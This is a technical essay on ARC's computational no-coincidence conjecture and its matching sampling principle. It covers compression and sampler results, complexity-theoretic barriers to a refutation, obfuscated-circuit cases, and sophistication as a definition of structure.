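Cryptography does rule it out for decoders without hints. Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information* that language compression works for typical outputs of every efficient sampler essentially if and only if one-way functions don't exist. Language compression works for every member of every set with a fast membership test only if randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly.

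These results don't carry over to ARC's verifier, which does get hints. Hu and colleagues point out the same contrast for a related kind of compression, which always works with hints but fails without them if NP problems are hard. They also give evidence that language compression needs hints even for typical members of sets with a fast membership test.

There is also an unconditional lower bound for decoders that have randomness but no hints. *Language Compression and Pseudorandom Generators* shows that, for some sets A of m-bit strings, descriptions need at least about m − log₂|A| bits. Circuits with P are so common that this bound is too low to matter. At n = 100 it would be at most about 35,400 bits, far below the size to which anyone is trying to compress a 27.9-million-bit circuit.

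### Circuits that no fast process is likely to make

Samplers are another way to get short descriptions. If a sampler running in time T outputs a string with probability at least δ, a fast decoder with access to a shared random string can recover the output from a description of about log₂(1/δ) bits, plus a term of order log T. *Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity with Applications to Average-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Kabanets and colleagues, 2022) uses this result, which needs no unproved assumption.

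ARC's own recipe outputs each circuit with probability 1/N, so it describes each one in log₂ N bits and saves nothing. A fast sampler for the commenter's uniform draw would save about n bits on every circuit with P, even if it sometimes output circuits without P and only came within a constant factor of the right probability for each circuit with P. The commenter's challenge is difficult because nobody has such a sampler, but anyone who found one would have most of a proof of the conjecture.

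*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) explains computational depth, which is the difference K^t − K. A string is deep if it has a short description that takes very long to decode. Any circuit that has P but is missed by the short-description verifier must be deep. At n = 100, its depth is at least about 90 bits, ignoring the fixed length of the program that makes the list, because the list shortens the circuit's description by 99 bits and no fast decoder shortens it by as many as 8.

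Fast samplers rarely produce deep strings. A sampler's typical output has a K of nearly log₂(1/δ), and by the result about samplers it also has a fast description of almost the same length. The chance that a fast sampler outputs a string of depth d is therefore at most about 2^(−d) times a polynomial factor. For large n, no efficient process, whether or not it plants P, has more than a negligible chance of producing a circuit that has P and escapes the short-description verifier.

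Such circuits may still exist, and the conjecture covers them. There is also no standard way to get from typical cases to all cases. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) study that step for the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of problems that includes NP and coNP. They prove that "easy on typical inputs" implies "easy on all inputs" exactly when a second implication holds, namely that if fast algorithms can estimate time-bounded description lengths with a generous margin in the time limit, they can also do so with a much smaller margin. They also show that the step can't be proved by any argument that would still work if every algorithm could use the same arbitrary extra subroutine, which rules out many standard techniques.

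## What would a refutation have to show?

A refutation would have to show that every verifier either misses some circuit with property P or accepts more than 1% of random circuits. Nobody has shown this. The most natural attempt would turn logical formulas into random-looking circuits. But if these circuits were close enough to random ones, that would contradict much of what most complexity theorists expect. If they only looked random to efficient tests, a verifier could use advice to tell them apart from random circuits.

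No finite set of circuits can refute the conjecture, because a verifier's program can contain a list of exceptions. A refuter has to show that every verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits also fails to accept some circuits with P, at infinitely many sizes. These missed circuits may differ between verifiers, but they can't all come from one efficient sampler that always plants P, because the random bits the sampler used to generate each circuit would work as advice for it.

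*On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with application to proof complexity* (Hirsch and Itsykson, 2009) defines a heuristic proof system. This is very similar to ARC's weakening of proof, which ARC believes is new. A heuristic proof system is a randomised checker with an error parameter d. Every theorem has a proof that the checker accepts with probability at least 1/2. For a random non-theorem, the chance that the checker accepts some proof with probability above 1/4 is less than 1/d. If the theorems are "this circuit has P", the non-theorems come from random circuits without P, and d is 100, this is ARC's verifier with coin tosses added.

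Hirsch and Itsykson also proved that, among algorithms that get no advice, one is at most polynomially slower than any other. This algorithm runs many candidate algorithms in parallel. When a candidate accepts the input, the algorithm tests that candidate on random non-theorems, and accepts the input if the candidate makes few mistakes. Without advice, a refuter would only have to show that this algorithm is too slow. The construction doesn't carry over directly to verifiers with advice, because testing a verifier on a random circuit would mean ruling out every possible advice string.

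### Certifying a hit without showing it

Anyone who knows a hit can prove that a circuit lacks P by showing it. The conjecture is equivalent to the claim that, for most random circuits, there is also a very different way to certify that a hit exists.

Suppose a verifier V satisfies the conjecture, and say that a circuit passes if V rejects it with every advice string. V accepts every circuit with P given some advice string, so every circuit that passes has a hit. V rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice, so those circuits pass. This is a coNP-type test, because every circuit that fails has short evidence that it fails. Conversely, given any coNP-type test that passes 99% of random circuits and never passes one without a hit, a verifier can use the evidence of failure as advice and accept exactly the circuits that fail.

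In this form, the conjecture is that there is a catalogue of suspicious structures such that 99% of random circuits contain none of them, and every circuit that contains none of them has a hit. A refutation must show that for every catalogue whose structures are absent from 99% of random circuits, some circuit has none of those structures and no hit.

If a fast deterministic algorithm could find hits in 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be true, because V could ignore the advice, run the algorithm, and accept unless it found a hit. So a refutation would also prove that no such algorithm exists. This is easy to believe, since finding a hit in a truly random permutation takes about 2^n trials, but nobody can prove it without assumptions.

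### Why 99% is so different from 100%

ARC notes that changing 99% to 100% would turn the conjecture into NP = coNP. The 100% has to refer to circuits that lack P, since V must accept the few random circuits that have it. V would then accept exactly the circuits with P, so its advice would be a proof of P. ARC's reduction turns any unsatisfiable formula into a circuit with P, and adding wires and gates that do nothing can give that circuit the same shape as ARC's random circuits. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short proof of unsatisfiability, which is what NP = coNP means.

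If NP = coNP, some verifier accepts exactly the circuits with the property, and the conjecture holds. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. Glauber De Bona, who wrote *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, leans towards thinking that the conjecture is false, but expects a refutation to be hard for this reason.

Most theorists, including ARC's researchers, believe that NP and coNP differ, but that doesn't settle the 99% version, because V is allowed to be wrong about every circuit that ARC's reduction produces. Those circuits have n idle wires, so a verifier that accepts every circuit with an idle wire accepts all of them, whether or not the original formula is satisfiable.

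Nobody has ruled out Heuristica, Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world in which some NP problems are hard in the worst case but all of them are easy on typical instances. In Heuristica, a fast algorithm would find hits in 99% of random circuits, so the conjecture would be true even if NP and coNP differed. Ilango and Lombardi (2025) point out in *Cryptography meets worst-case complexity* that, as far as anyone knows, NP could be easy on average and exponentially hard in the worst case. In October 2026 Goldberg and colleagues still described the step from worst-case to average-case hardness as a central problem. Deriving a refutation from NP ≠ coNP alone would solve a version of that problem.

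Even if typical instances are hard, the exact and approximate questions can have different answers. Itsykson and Sokolov's *On fast heuristic non-deterministic algorithms and short heuristic proofs* constructs a problem that algorithms with hints can solve if they are allowed a few errors, but can't solve exactly unless NP = coNP. If NP has problems that are hard on average, efficient algorithms without hints can't solve this problem even with a few errors. ARC is betting that P behaves similarly.

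### Turning formulas into random-looking circuits

A refuter who is willing to assume more than NP ≠ coNP might look for a randomised map R, which runs in polynomial time and turns any formula D into a reversible circuit, such that:

- if D is unsatisfiable, R(D) has P whatever the coins;
- if D is satisfiable, then any verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits accepts R(D), with any advice, with probability at most 1/3.

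If R and a verifier V satisfying the conjecture both existed, a prover could convince a sceptical checker that D is unsatisfiable:

1. The checker tosses coins and sends them to the prover. Both use them to compute the circuit R(D).
2. The prover sends back an advice string.
3. The checker accepts if V accepts the circuit with that advice.

If D is unsatisfiable, the circuit has P and the right advice always works. If D is satisfiable, no advice works more than a third of the time, and repeating the exchange makes the chance of error arbitrarily small. AM is the class of problems that a prover and checker can handle in this way. So R and the conjecture together would put all of coNP inside AM, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to a few levels. Most theorists reject such a collapse, so finding R would be a good reason to reject the conjecture.

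### A match that is too close

The simplest way to meet the second condition is to make R(D) nearly indistinguishable from a random circuit whenever D is satisfiable. The statistical distance between two samplers is the largest gap in acceptance probability that any test can achieve, however slow the test. If the distance between R(D) and a random circuit is at most 0.1, V accepts R(D) with probability at most 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, which is below 1/3.

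But such a map would put coNP inside AM even without assuming the conjecture. The checker secretly tosses a fair coin, draws a circuit from R(D) or from ARC's recipe depending on the result, and asks the prover which source it came from.

- If D is unsatisfiable, R's circuits all have P and almost no random circuits do. A prover with unlimited time checks for P and answers correctly almost every time.
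- If D is satisfiable, the two sources are so similar that nobody can answer correctly with probability above 55%. The chance of getting twenty answers right in a row is below one in 100,000.

Here the checker's coins are secret, but a theorem of Goldwasser and Sipser converts such exchanges into ones with open coins.

This is an instance of the standard problem of deciding whether two samplers are statistically close or far apart. Bitansky, Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan (2016), in *Structure vs. Hardness through the Obfuscation Lens*, explain that this problem is complete for SZK, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in that class. SZK contains the problems whose answers a prover can establish without revealing anything else. SZK and the class of its problems' complements both lie inside AM, so SZK cannot contain an NP-hard problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The map R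 would put an NP-hard problem in SZK, so a refuter who rejects such a collapse can't also assume that R exists in this form.

### Earlier barriers

Complexity theorists met a similar obstacle when they tried to show that NP problems are hard on typical instances if they are hard at all. In *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* (1993), Feigenbaum and Fortnow studied reductions that solve any instance of a problem using the answers to random instances of it. The random instances are all chosen before any answers are known, and the distribution of each depends only on the length of the original instance. They proved that no NP-complete problem has such a reduction unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level.

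In the proof, a prover answers the reduction's questions for the checker. A yes answer needs a certificate, so the prover can lie only by answering no. The checker knows in advance what fraction of the answers should be yes. If the reduction asks 10 questions, the checker runs it 9,000 times and accepts up to 600 fewer yes answers than expected for each question. To corrupt every run, the prover must lie at least 900 times about at least one of the questions. The checker misses this only if the correct answers to that question include at least 300 more yes answers than expected, which has a probability of at most e^(−20).

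Bogdanov and Trevisan, in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, removed the condition on how the queries are distributed. As *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) states the result, the reduction makes all its queries at once and works with any source of answers that is right about all but a 1/n^c fraction of instances. If such a reduction connects an NP-hard problem to typical instances of an NP problem, then unsatisfiable formulas have short proofs of unsatisfiability, given extra information that depends only on the formula's length, and the hierarchy would again collapse to its third level.

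This theorem doesn't apply directly to ARC's conjecture. P is so rare that a source that always answers "this circuit lacks P" is right about more than 99% of random circuits, and giving that answer requires no help. A refuter's reduction would have to use the fact that V never misses a circuit with P, whereas Bogdanov and Trevisan allow mistakes in both directions.

Their main idea still works, though. They separate the queries that a reduction makes unusually often from the rest. Suppose R's second condition held for *every* set containing at most 1% of random circuits, even if no verifier could recognise the set. Let N be the number of circuits that ARC's recipe can produce. At most N/128 circuits can each have probability 128/N or more of being R's output on D. That is less than 1% of N, so if D is satisfiable, R must usually avoid these circuits.

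If D is unsatisfiable, all of R's outputs are among the very few circuits that have P. By the calculation in the third section, nearly every output then has probability at least 10^6/N when n = 100. A prover can use Goldwasser and Sipser's hashing method to show that an output's probability is this high. This would again put coNP inside AM.

To avoid this, a refuter has to use the fact that V is an efficient program and not an arbitrary set of circuits. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* identifies the same gap in Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem, which doesn't cover reductions that use the code of the algorithm that answers their queries. The theorem also doesn't cover reductions that choose later queries based on earlier answers.

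### A match that only fools efficient tests

Suppose R's outputs for satisfiable formulas only have to pass efficient tests of randomness. Cryptography suggests a way to build such a map. Valiant and Vazirani showed how to add random constraints to a satisfiable formula so that, with a fair chance, exactly one satisfying input remains. ARC's reduction then gives a reversible circuit with exactly 2^n hits, one for each setting of the n idle wires. A random permutation also has 2^n hits on average. If D is unsatisfiable, the circuit has no hits.

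The designer can now add the secret scrambling permutations from the previous candidate, which preserve the number of hits, and obfuscate the result. If D is satisfiable, the circuit should behave like a random permutation in any feasible number of tests. Its gates would also have to look like those of a random circuit. iO doesn't guarantee this, but local mixing might achieve it.

This map still fails, because the advice can contain D, the scrambling keys and all the coins. A verifier can use that advice to rerun the map, and it then accepts the circuit whether or not D is satisfiable. If the constrained formula and the keys together take well under 3n bits, the verifier also accepts very few random circuits, by the same count of functions as for the obfuscated candidate in the fourth section.

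The short-description verifier limits such maps more generally. The formula and the map's coins describe the output, so the verifier accepts every output unless the two together take about as many bits as a random circuit's description. At n = 100, a map for formulas of 10,000 bits therefore needs roughly 27.9 million coins. It would have to make nearly as many random choices as ARC's recipe does and still guarantee P whenever the formula is unsatisfiable.

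The refuter needs circuits with P that no verifier can accept without also accepting too many random ones. This requirement is more one-sided than asking for circuits that look random even to tests with hints. One such test is "This circuit has a hit", with the hit as the hint. Nearly all random circuits pass it, so circuits that looked random to every such test would almost always have a hit too, and therefore lack P.

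### Could stronger assumptions fill the gap?

Ilango and Lombardi assume that iO resists attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. They also assume, roughly, that a checker for unsatisfiable circuits with n inputs must have size almost 2^n, even with hints. From these assumptions they construct families of pseudorandom generators for which no attack does much better than guessing seeds. For a 128-bit seed, an attacker who takes 2^80 steps gains an advantage of about 2^(−48), up to polynomial factors.

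The construction turns worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. Suppose a circuit C outputs 1 on exactly one unknown input w. For a random string z, the circuit C(x XOR z) outputs 1 only at w XOR z, a uniformly random input. This new circuit computes the same function as a simple program that outputs 1 at one random input. After obfuscation, no efficient test can distinguish the two. An algorithm that finds this input in typical obfuscated programs therefore also finds w XOR z in the obfuscated new circuit, and XORing the answer with z gives w.

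For pseudorandom generators, Ilango and Lombardi show that an attack with running time T and advantage ε would give an algorithm that guesses slightly better than chance whether a circuit with at most one satisfying input is satisfiable. A prover can then show that a circuit is unsatisfiable by proving that the algorithm outputs "unsatisfiable" too often. They improve Goldwasser and Sipser's method so that the work this takes grows like T/ε rather than T/ε². An attack with a small enough T/ε would therefore contradict the assumption about hints.

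Ilango and Lombardi's result doesn't transfer to ARC's conjecture. The prover and the hints appear only in the proof. The resulting generators are secure against ordinary algorithms, which get no hints, but ARC's verifier gets hints and can use them to learn the coins. Ilango and Lombardi also choose a distribution that suits their argument, whereas a refuter has to work with ARC's random circuits.

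If NP and coNP differ, iO cannot be secure against tests with hints, so a refutation cannot assume that it is. If it were secure, a test that accepts any circuit the obfuscator can produce from C₀ with some choice of coins would also almost always accept obfuscations of any equivalent circuit C₁ of the same size. As in the fourth section, the matching coins would be a short proof that C₀ and C₁ are equivalent. Every unsatisfiable circuit would then have a short proof that it is equivalent to a constant one, so NP would equal coNP and the conjecture would be true.

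Other results come closer because they cover algorithms with hints. Ren and colleagues discuss range avoidance, the problem of finding a string that a given function with longer outputs than inputs never produces. Ilango, Li and Williams showed that this is hard for deterministic algorithms if NP ≠ coNP and a strong form of iO exists. Chen and Li extended the result to algorithms with hints by assuming that certain versions of LWE or of learning parity with noise are hard even for such algorithms. As refutations of the conjecture, though, these results have the same problem as the generator circuits. The algorithms have to produce a string that is certainly outside the function's range, while ARC's verifier only needs evidence that a given string is probably outside it.

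### Attacking a stronger version

Someone trying to refute the conjecture might prefer to attack a version in which V may wrongly accept only, say, one random circuit in a million. De Bona shows that, under an extra assumption, refuting this version would refute the original too.

Suppose V satisfies the original conjecture, and call a circuit a false positive if it lacks P but V accepts it with some advice. The advice and a hit together form a short certificate that a circuit is a false positive, so recognizing false positives is an NP problem. Deciding whether a circuit has a hit is NP-complete, so there is an efficient reduction f such that C is a false positive exactly when f(C) has a hit. The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C).

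If C has P, it isn't a false positive, so f(C) also has P, and V accepts both with suitable advice. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks P, and the new verifier rejects C unless V wrongly accepts f(C). De Bona also assumes that one can always choose f so that V correctly rejects f(C) for at least a fixed fraction δ of the false positives, which he calls Reduction-Regularity. Each round then multiplies the error by at most 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, it takes 88 rounds to reduce the error from 1% to one in a million.

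If each reduction squares the size of the circuit, the exponent in the running time doubles every round, and after 88 rounds it has grown by a factor of about 3 × 10^26. The running time is still polynomial because the number of rounds is fixed, but the same method can't reach an error that shrinks as n grows.

ARC's reduction wouldn't satisfy the assumption for every verifier, because it leaves wires idle. A verifier that accepts all circuits with idle wires would be wrong about every f(C) that has a hit, so δ would be zero. De Bona suggests passing through several reductions to remove such structure, and thinks the assumption is quite reasonable. But f would then have to resemble the map R, since it must send some formulas to circuits with P and others to circuits that V often rejects. Unlike R, which must succeed on every satisfiable formula, f only has to succeed on a fraction of V's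 false positives.

De Bona also described a stronger assumption, under which the cost would grow only in proportion to the number of rounds if every reduction had the same polynomial cost. Neyman pointed out that this would remove all errors. There are about 2^(27.9 million) random circuits at n = 100, so with δ = 0.1 about 180 million rounds would reduce the error to less than one circuit. The number of rounds is polynomial in the circuit's size, so the conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP. Neyman thinks such an equivalence is unlikely to be easy to show.

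If a refuter's efficient sampler always plants P, a verifier that reruns the sampler already accepts almost no random circuits. Aiming at a smaller error therefore doesn't help the refuter, even if Reduction-Regularity holds.

### Could the question be undecidable?

ARC expects the conjecture, if true, to be independent of ZFC because lucky circuits might exist at large n. A verifier that looks for structure might miss such a circuit, so a proof that it accepts every circuit with P would have to show that there are no lucky circuits. A verifier that accepts whenever a fast algorithm fails to find a hit would avoid this obstacle because it would accept lucky circuits too, and someone might be able to prove that it works. But that would require a fast way to find hits in random circuits, which ARC has no reason to expect.

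Suppose a particular verifier V has fixed limits on its running time and advice. If the claim "V accepts every circuit with P" is false, a single missed circuit and a long but finite calculation can prove it false. So if the axioms can't settle the claim, it must be true. ARC thinks it is realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works, even if nobody can ever prove that it does.

The conjecture as a whole says that *some* verifier works. If it is false, every verifier fails, and for any particular verifier, someone could in principle find circuits that it gets wrong. But a refutation needs a single argument that covers every verifier, and it might not be possible to derive one from the axioms.

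## Is a construction record really an explanation?

Part of a construction record can be an explanation. The record consists of a program and the random choices used in running it. The program may contain the reason a circuit has property P, while the random choices mostly identify which circuit came out. The formal conjecture doesn't distinguish between the two, so a verifier can satisfy it without finding a reason. ARC's later claims are stricter, and under them some records are too long or too slow to use.

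### Accepting a circuit for the wrong reason

The verifiers that rerun a sampler or look for a short description don't need information about why a circuit has P. For example, at n = 100, the 40,320 possible gates can be divided into two equal classes. A random circuit has a million gates, so about 500,000 come from each class, give or take 500. If a circuit has 503,200 gates from one class, this imbalance alone shortens its description by more than eight bits, and the short-description verifier accepts it. If the circuit also has P, the imbalance is very unlikely to be the reason.

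ARC doesn't regard this as cheating. Hilton gave gate proportions as an example of what a verifier might check, because a verifier only has to detect structure that *could* accompany P. One commenter still wanted intermediate steps between the intuitive idea of "structural" and the 99% clause, and suggested measuring structure more directly.

The random coin flips used to build a circuit can be just as uninformative. Suppose a sampler draws random nine-wire circuits until it finds one that never sends an input ending in three zeros to an output ending in three zeros. Roughly one in 10,000 qualifies, so the search is quick. The sampler then installs this block in a large circuit, placing the block's last three wires among the circuit's last n, and lets no other gate touch those three. The whole circuit then has P.

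The sampler's coins record thousands of failures and one success. They show how the sampler found the block, but the block works by luck, and the only reason anyone can give for its working is that it passes on all 64 relevant inputs. Better advice would identify the nine wires so that the verifier could check the 64 inputs.

In other cases the record does contain a reason. The example sampler in the third section always flips the last wire once, and a proof of this is a good explanation of P. Both kinds of record count under the formal conjecture, which is one way it could be true for unsatisfying reasons, a possibility ARC concedes.

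### Does near-linear advice exclude the coins?

ARC's stricter version of the conjecture allows advice only slightly longer than the circuit. The generator circuit's explanation still fits within that limit, since a list of idle wires is short. But an obfuscator can use far more random bits than the advice could hold.

For the obfuscated candidate in the fourth section, the verifier does not need the obfuscator's coins, because the two scrambling keys and the string s completely determine the function. The verifier computes this function's output on the all-zeros input, runs the finished circuit on the same input, and accepts if the results match. By the count in that section, a random circuit almost never passes this test, whatever the advice.

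So the original circuit can serve as advice even if the verifier doesn't have time to check that it is equivalent to the finished one. A longer original requires more test inputs. For a 10,000-bit original at n = 100, 34 inputs would suffice, provided a random circuit's outputs on them are close enough to independent. The verifier is fast and its advice is short, but it accepts because a few outputs match, which strengthens the triviality objection.

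Excess coins also need not make the record much longer than the circuit. Suppose an obfuscator uses trillions of coins to produce a 25-million-bit circuit. There are at most 2^(25 million) such circuits, so those that each appear with probability below 2^(−25 million − 100) have a total probability below 2^(−100). Nearly every output is therefore at least as likely as that cutoff, which means a vast number of coin strings produce it. By the result about samplers in the fifth section, a description of little more than 25 million bits can pick out one of these coin strings if the decoder also has a shared random string. The decoder still has to run the obfuscator, so a limit on running time is harder to meet than a limit on length.

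### The matching sampling principle

The later claim from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) limits time as well as length, and it involves numerical estimates instead of acceptance or rejection. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls it the matching sampling principle (MSP). The principle concerns a model M_θ, where M is an architecture (such as a type of neural network) and θ is its list of parameters. The model takes a context c and an input x, both random bit strings, and outputs a number. The task is to estimate the model's average output over x for a given c.

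The obvious method is to run the model on random inputs and average the results. With 1/ε² runs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. For example, ε = 0.1 means 100 runs and an error of a hundredth of the variance. The MSP states that for every architecture M there is an estimator Est such that, for every θ, there is advice π of length O(|θ|) with which, for every ε > 0:

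1. Est(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most O(1/ε²) times as long as one run of M_θ;
2. E_c[(Est(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]];
3. Est is mechanistic.

Here E_c and E_x are averages over random c and random x, and O(|θ|) means at most some constant multiple of the number of bits in θ. (In the "train and explain" version, a second algorithm must also be able to produce the advice while the model trains.)

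The contexts prevent the advice π from simply containing the answer. An earlier draft had no contexts, so π could contain the model's average output and Est could copy it. With 100-bit contexts, there are about 10^30 answers, and a million bits of advice, at 20 bits per answer, could list only 50,000 of them.

The generator circuit from the second section shows how the MSP is meant to work. At n = 100, let the context c be a 100-bit pattern, and let the model output 1 if the circuit's output ends in c, and 0 otherwise. Only inputs ending in 100 zeros count, so the average over x is the fraction of relevant inputs whose outputs end in c. All the outputs depend on a 50-bit seed, so they end in at most 2^50 of the 2^100 possible patterns. For a random c, the average is therefore almost always 0.

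If every seed gives a different pattern, always answering 0 has an average squared error of about 2^(−150). Sampling has an error of ε² × 2^(−100), so it needs 2^50 runs to do as well. In that time, Est could try every seed and find the exact answer, provided it has the list of idle wires, which identifies the 50 input bits that matter. So the advice has to describe something real about the circuit.

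Property P, however, asks about only one of the 2^100 patterns, and the average over c barely depends on any single pattern. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher's sequence of posts, a current ARC researcher says that one explanation roughly as long as the model should answer typical questions about it, but that a very specific n-bit question may need another n bits of advice. For P, those bits could simply state that there are no hits. The MSP therefore tests whether someone understands the circuit as a whole, and doesn't supply a stricter test of explanations for P.

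### What does "mechanistic" rule out?

The first two conditions describe the running time and expected error of random sampling, so sampling satisfies them by definition for every circuit, however well obfuscated. A counterexample to the MSP therefore requires showing that no mechanistic estimator satisfies both, and "mechanistic" has no formal definition.

ARC's informal rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. ARC illustrates this with a function that equals +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we want its average over the numbers up to 2^30, and we check 1,000 of them and find that 520 give +1 and 480 give −1. These values add up to 40, so sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that the values are independent and average zero. It still presumes an average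 of zero for the unchecked values, so its estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. If the presumption is wrong, ARC expects that some advice can explain why.

Choosing which numbers to check at random is perfectly acceptable. The rule only forbids treating them as representative of the rest.

ARC tried to replace the rule with a formal test. After t runs, sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/t, so its cumulative error grows without limit, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, enough to keep the cumulative error finite. If so, researchers could have searched for estimators that pass this test without first defining "mechanistic".

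*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model and checked in the proof assistant Lean. It applies to a setting that counts how often an estimator looks up values of random functions, not how many steps it takes. Extending it to ordinary computation may require assuming that some problem is computationally hard, the kind of assumption cryptography provides.

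The test was also too easy to pass. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly instead of randomly, aren't mechanistic but often beat random sampling in the same way. Hilton and colleagues say the counterexample is only weak evidence against the MSP. But it does count against a bolder claim in *Returning to ARC* (2026), where Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that ARC believes mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on all problems.

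*Explaining computational phenomena* (Christiano, 2026), presented at a mathematics institute in August, formalizes the broader conjecture that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation. As of December, ARC still called its definition of "mechanistic" informal.

### An obfuscated circuit under these limits

A circuit can read c and x but have an output that depends only on c. To build one, a designer chooses a 128-bit key, builds a small circuit that uses the key to turn c into a random-looking bit, and obfuscates it. In any context, the output is the same for every x, so its variance is zero. This makes the right-hand side of the second condition zero, so the estimator must give exactly the right answer in every context, which sampling does with one run per context.

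Without advice, a mechanistic estimator has no reason to think that the circuit gives the same output for different values of x. It may run the circuit once and see a 1, but it still answers about 1/2. The Alignment Research Center describes a similar case. If a naive argument suggests that a circuit's average output is 0, but 100 test runs all give 1, a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2^n, where n is the number of input bits. It may answer 1 only if the advice explains why the circuit always outputs 1.

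To see which advice would be admissible, suppose the obfuscator is local mixing and the finished circuit has a million gates. At about 25 bits per gate, θ is 25 million bits long. With the figures from the fourth section, a record of 460,000 replacements is about 83 million bits long, or 3.3 times as long as θ. The more cautious version has 34 billion replacements, and its record is about 6.2 trillion bits long, or about 250,000 times as long as θ. Even at one step per replacement, reading that record takes as long as running the circuit 34,000 times.

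| Advice | Length in bits | Time, in runs of the circuit | Exact answer? | Can the estimator check the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | No | – |
| "The output ignores x" | A few | 1 | Yes | No |
| Original circuit and key | Less than θ | Less than 1 | Yes | No |
| 460,000 replacements | 83 million | At least 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 34 billion replacements | 6.2 trillion | At least 34,000 | Yes | Yes |

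The MSP allows a record to be a constant multiple of |θ| in length, so whether a record is too long depends on how it grows with the circuit, not on its length at any one size. The record stays within the limit if the number of replacements grows no faster than the circuit, but it eventually exceeds any constant multiple of |θ| if that number grows like the square of the circuit's size. The time limit also loosens as ε shrinks, and at ε = 0.005 the estimator may take as long as 40,000 runs. But the MSP must hold for every ε, including ε = 1, where the estimator has time for only a constant number of runs.

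The original circuit easily meets both limits and gives exact answers, but the estimator can't verify it. The no-coincidence conjecture needs some check, because without one the same advice would make the verifier accept every random circuit. The MSP needs no check because it compares the estimate with the true average, so misleading advice fails the second condition. The Alignment Research Center explicitly allows advice that the estimator can't verify.

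Its own example of advice goes even further. It tells the estimator that only the first 10 bits of the input affect the output, but need not explain why, even if the structural reasons are complicated. By that standard, "the output ignores x" is a complete explanation of the obfuscated circuit.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea of an explanation. If Est can accept without proof that a circuit ignores x, it's unclear why it shouldn't also accept without proof that 100 chosen inputs are representative, which would allow sampling again. ARC answers that the advice shouldn't include claims about anything that happened by accident, but may include the claim that something selected θ for an unusual feature. A record of selection, like the search for the nine-wire block, can therefore count as an explanation.

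In ARC's illustration, each θ makes the model behave like an unrelated random function. Suppose θ has 1,000 bits, there are about a million inputs, and someone picks the θ whose average output is furthest from 1/2. The best of 2^1,000 random functions has an average of about 0.518 (or 0.482), which is about 37 standard deviations from 1/2. After about 750 runs, sampling is more accurate than an estimator that presumes 1/2. To find the bias, the estimator would have to try most of the million inputs, or roughly 1,000 times as many runs. So if ARC required verifiable advice, it would allow |θ| times as much running time.

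That larger allowance would also help with the obfuscated circuit. At ε = 1, it comes to 25 million runs, enough for 34 billion replacements at about 700 steps each. The record would still be far too long unless its coins can be compressed as described above. A designer could also choose a slower obfuscator that exceeds even this time limit.

The obfuscated circuit is therefore an unresolved case, not a counterexample. Under ARC's version of the MSP, the original circuit is admissible advice if trusting it counts as mechanistic. If advice had to be verifiable, the construction record of a slow obfuscator would be inadmissible, but nobody has ruled out a quicker proof that the finished circuit ignores x. Comparing the two circuits on a few test inputs was enough for the no-coincidence conjecture, but it wouldn't count here because it relies on the assumption that untested inputs behave like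 tested ones.

ARC can't dismiss the case as a brute fact either. In 2025 it was willing to leave some facts about a computation unexplained, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. The comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* drops this exception and says that everything in a purely computational system should have an explanation. ARC also can't avoid obfuscated programs by choosing a simpler architecture, because the MSP covers even a universal Turing machine, which can run any program up to a time limit.

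### Structure as sophistication

A definition of structure would help separate the informative part of a construction record from the rest. Michael Winer of ARC proposes one based on sophistication, which measures only the pattern in a string, whereas Kolmogorov complexity also counts random detail. Informally, a string's sophistication is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set containing the string, where the set must be small enough that the string looks like a random member of it.

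For example, suppose we pick 32 arbitrary blocks of 10 bits each and make a million-bit string by choosing one at random 100,000 times. Each choice takes 5 bits, so the choices take 500,000 bits in total. The list of allowed blocks takes only about 200 bits, since there are about 2^202 ways to choose 32 of the 1,024 possible blocks. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore just over 500,000 bits, but its sophistication is only about 200 bits plus a short fixed program. A completely random string of the same length has a complexity of a million bits and a sophistication of almost zero, because no set describes it better than the set of all strings of that length.

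For a planted circuit, this separates the sampler's program from its random bits. The program specifies a set of circuits in which the last wire flips exactly once, and the random bits pick one of them. Only the program counts as structure, and it is enough to explain P, because every circuit in the set has P. Winer describes the general aim as treating an unusual object as a typical member of some other distribution, so that methods for typical cases apply to it.

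Without a time limit, this would explain too much. The set of all circuits with P has a very short description and contains every circuit that needs explaining, but nobody can use the set without testing circuits for P. ARC therefore wants versions of sophistication in which the programs must run quickly.

Winer's example is AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself. It had no training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine its weights. A program that contains these is very short, but it has to repeat all of training to produce the weights. Winer suggests that the right advice might be a series of programs that starts with this one, each longer and faster than the last. An estimator could then use whichever program it had time to run.

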